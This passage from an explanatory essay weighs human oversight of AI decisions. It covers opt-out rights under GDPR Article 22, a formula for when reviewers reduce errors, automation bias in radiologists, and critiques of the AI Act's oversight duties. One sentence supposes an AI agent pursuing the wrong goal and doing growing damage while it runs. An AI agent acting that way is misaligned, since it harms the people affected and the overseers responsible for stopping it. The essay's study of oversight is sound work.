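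An opt-out rate reflects the design of the choice as much as people's preferences, and so does a high rate of refusal. If a hospital used AI only for patients who signed a consent form and few signed, that would not show that the rest dreaded AI.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a right that people have to invoke or a ban that protects them by default. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, favours the ban, because companies could otherwise count on people not knowing about the right or not enforcing it. Some scholars prefer to interpret it as a right that individuals invoke, which fits the article's wording. The choice would matter much less if everyone could be expected to know and use their rights.

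An option that few people use can still be valuable. Suppose that an AI wrongly rejects 2 per cent of valid benefit claims, that asking for a human takes €50 worth of effort, and that the human always corrects the mistake, which saves the claimant €5,000. If only the wrongly rejected claimants ask, the option is worth an average of

0.02 × (€5,000 − €50) = €99

for every claimant with a valid claim, although 98 per cent never use it. Claimants don't know in advance which group they will fall into, so it makes sense for all of them to want the right.

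This calculation includes only expected harm. If people also value having a choice, those who never use the option benefit too, since they know they could leave. The option could also protect them by giving the office a reason to keep its AI accurate, because mistakes would send more people to the human desk. But the opt-out rate would also be low if most people were indifferent. To find out whether people who never use the option value it, researchers would have to remove it for a random group and see whether those who had never used it objected.

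Some people may also decide not to opt out because they fear it will count against them, as it could in the model based on the hiring experiment. A patient, for example, may worry that her doctor will think she is difficult. If so, opt-out rates reflect people's willingness to stand out as well as their wish to avoid AI.

### Whether overseers catch errors

Human oversight reduces expected harm only if the human improves on the AI's decisions. Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, that a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, and that the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of the decisions that were right. The final error rate is

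p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

and it is lower than the AI's own error rate only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f

This condition is easy to meet when the AI is inaccurate. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct decisions, the error rate falls from 20 to 14 per cent. If the AI is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 6.8 per cent. So as AI improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it to avoid raising the error rate. In Dietvorst's experiment, people who could freely adjust a model's forecasts made them less accurate.

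Reviewers can also fail by relying too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias that researchers documented in aviation and other fields long before modern AI. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

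By the formula, the experienced radiologists (d = 0.46, f = 0.18) would improve on an AI's ratings only if the AI was wrong more than about 28 per cent of the time. For the least experienced, the threshold is about 50 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the ratings had several categories and many of the errors were probably near misses, not overlooked cancers. They still suggest that expertise alone does not make someone an effective overseer.

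Constant checking does not guarantee effective oversight either. In the group-chat experiment, people who approved every message from their AI agent were only slightly better at recognising leaks than people who could merely watch.

The AI Act mentions automation bias, but Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and creates a duty to enable awareness that will be difficult to enforce. An official with 90 seconds per case may know all about automation bias and still lack the time to check the system's output, and the provider, which carries most of the legal duty, does not set her caseload.

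Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. In his view, such oversight is harmful because it lets governments justify using flawed algorithms and shifts the blame to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

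### The case for keeping overseers

Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures come from poorly designed oversight and that better designs exist. In the group-chat experiment, people became better at recognising leaks when they were consulted only about sensitive messages. In the bike-rental experiment, some participants improved on a good model's predictions, though most did not.

Besides checking individual decisions, an overseer under Article 14 must watch for anomalies and be able to stop the system. A benefits official who misses most individual errors might still notice that rejections of self-employed claimants have doubled since last month, and prevent thousands of mistakes by switching the system off. Experiments that score people case by case don't measure this ability to spot a pattern and intervene. It matters especially for AI agents that act on their own, since an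 agent pursuing the wrong goal could do more damage the longer it runs.

Green's proposal is compatible with this reply. Both sides could accept a rule that an organisation must test its reviewers on cases with known errors, publish how many they catch, and change the arrangement if they catch too few. But Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the evidence exists, while a defender might think that a weak check is better than none. The formula supports the defender's view only if reviewers rarely change correct decisions to wrong ones.

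Oversight can reassure people whether or not it works. Job applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejections, but they couldn't know how often the manager overturned one. They may have been reassured because they overestimated how much the review reduced their expected harm. Or they may have thought that a person owed them some attention even if the result stayed the same.

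Felt control and actual control can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the group-chat experiment when the agent asked for approval less often. A company that only wanted to calm its customers could exploit this by adding a few prominent approval buttons that change very little.

Reviewing appeals may be a better use of human attention than routine oversight, because people who appeal are more likely to have received a wrong decision. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of all cases but in 20 per cent of those that people appeal. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions but makes 5 per cent of correct ones wrong would raise the error rate from 2 to 5.7 per cent if she checked every case. If she checked only the appeals, she would cut the error rate among them from 20 to 12 per cent. The Johns Hopkins respondents' strong support for a right to a human after an adverse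 decision therefore makes sense as a way to reduce harm, even for people who don't value control for its own sake.

This advantage depends on people knowing they can appeal and being able to do so. A claimant who has just lost her income, reads the language poorly or doesn't realise an AI was involved may never ask for a review, and the mistake in her case will stand. Routine oversight at least covers people who don't complain, and an office could focus it by having staff check rejections that look unusual without waiting for an appeal.
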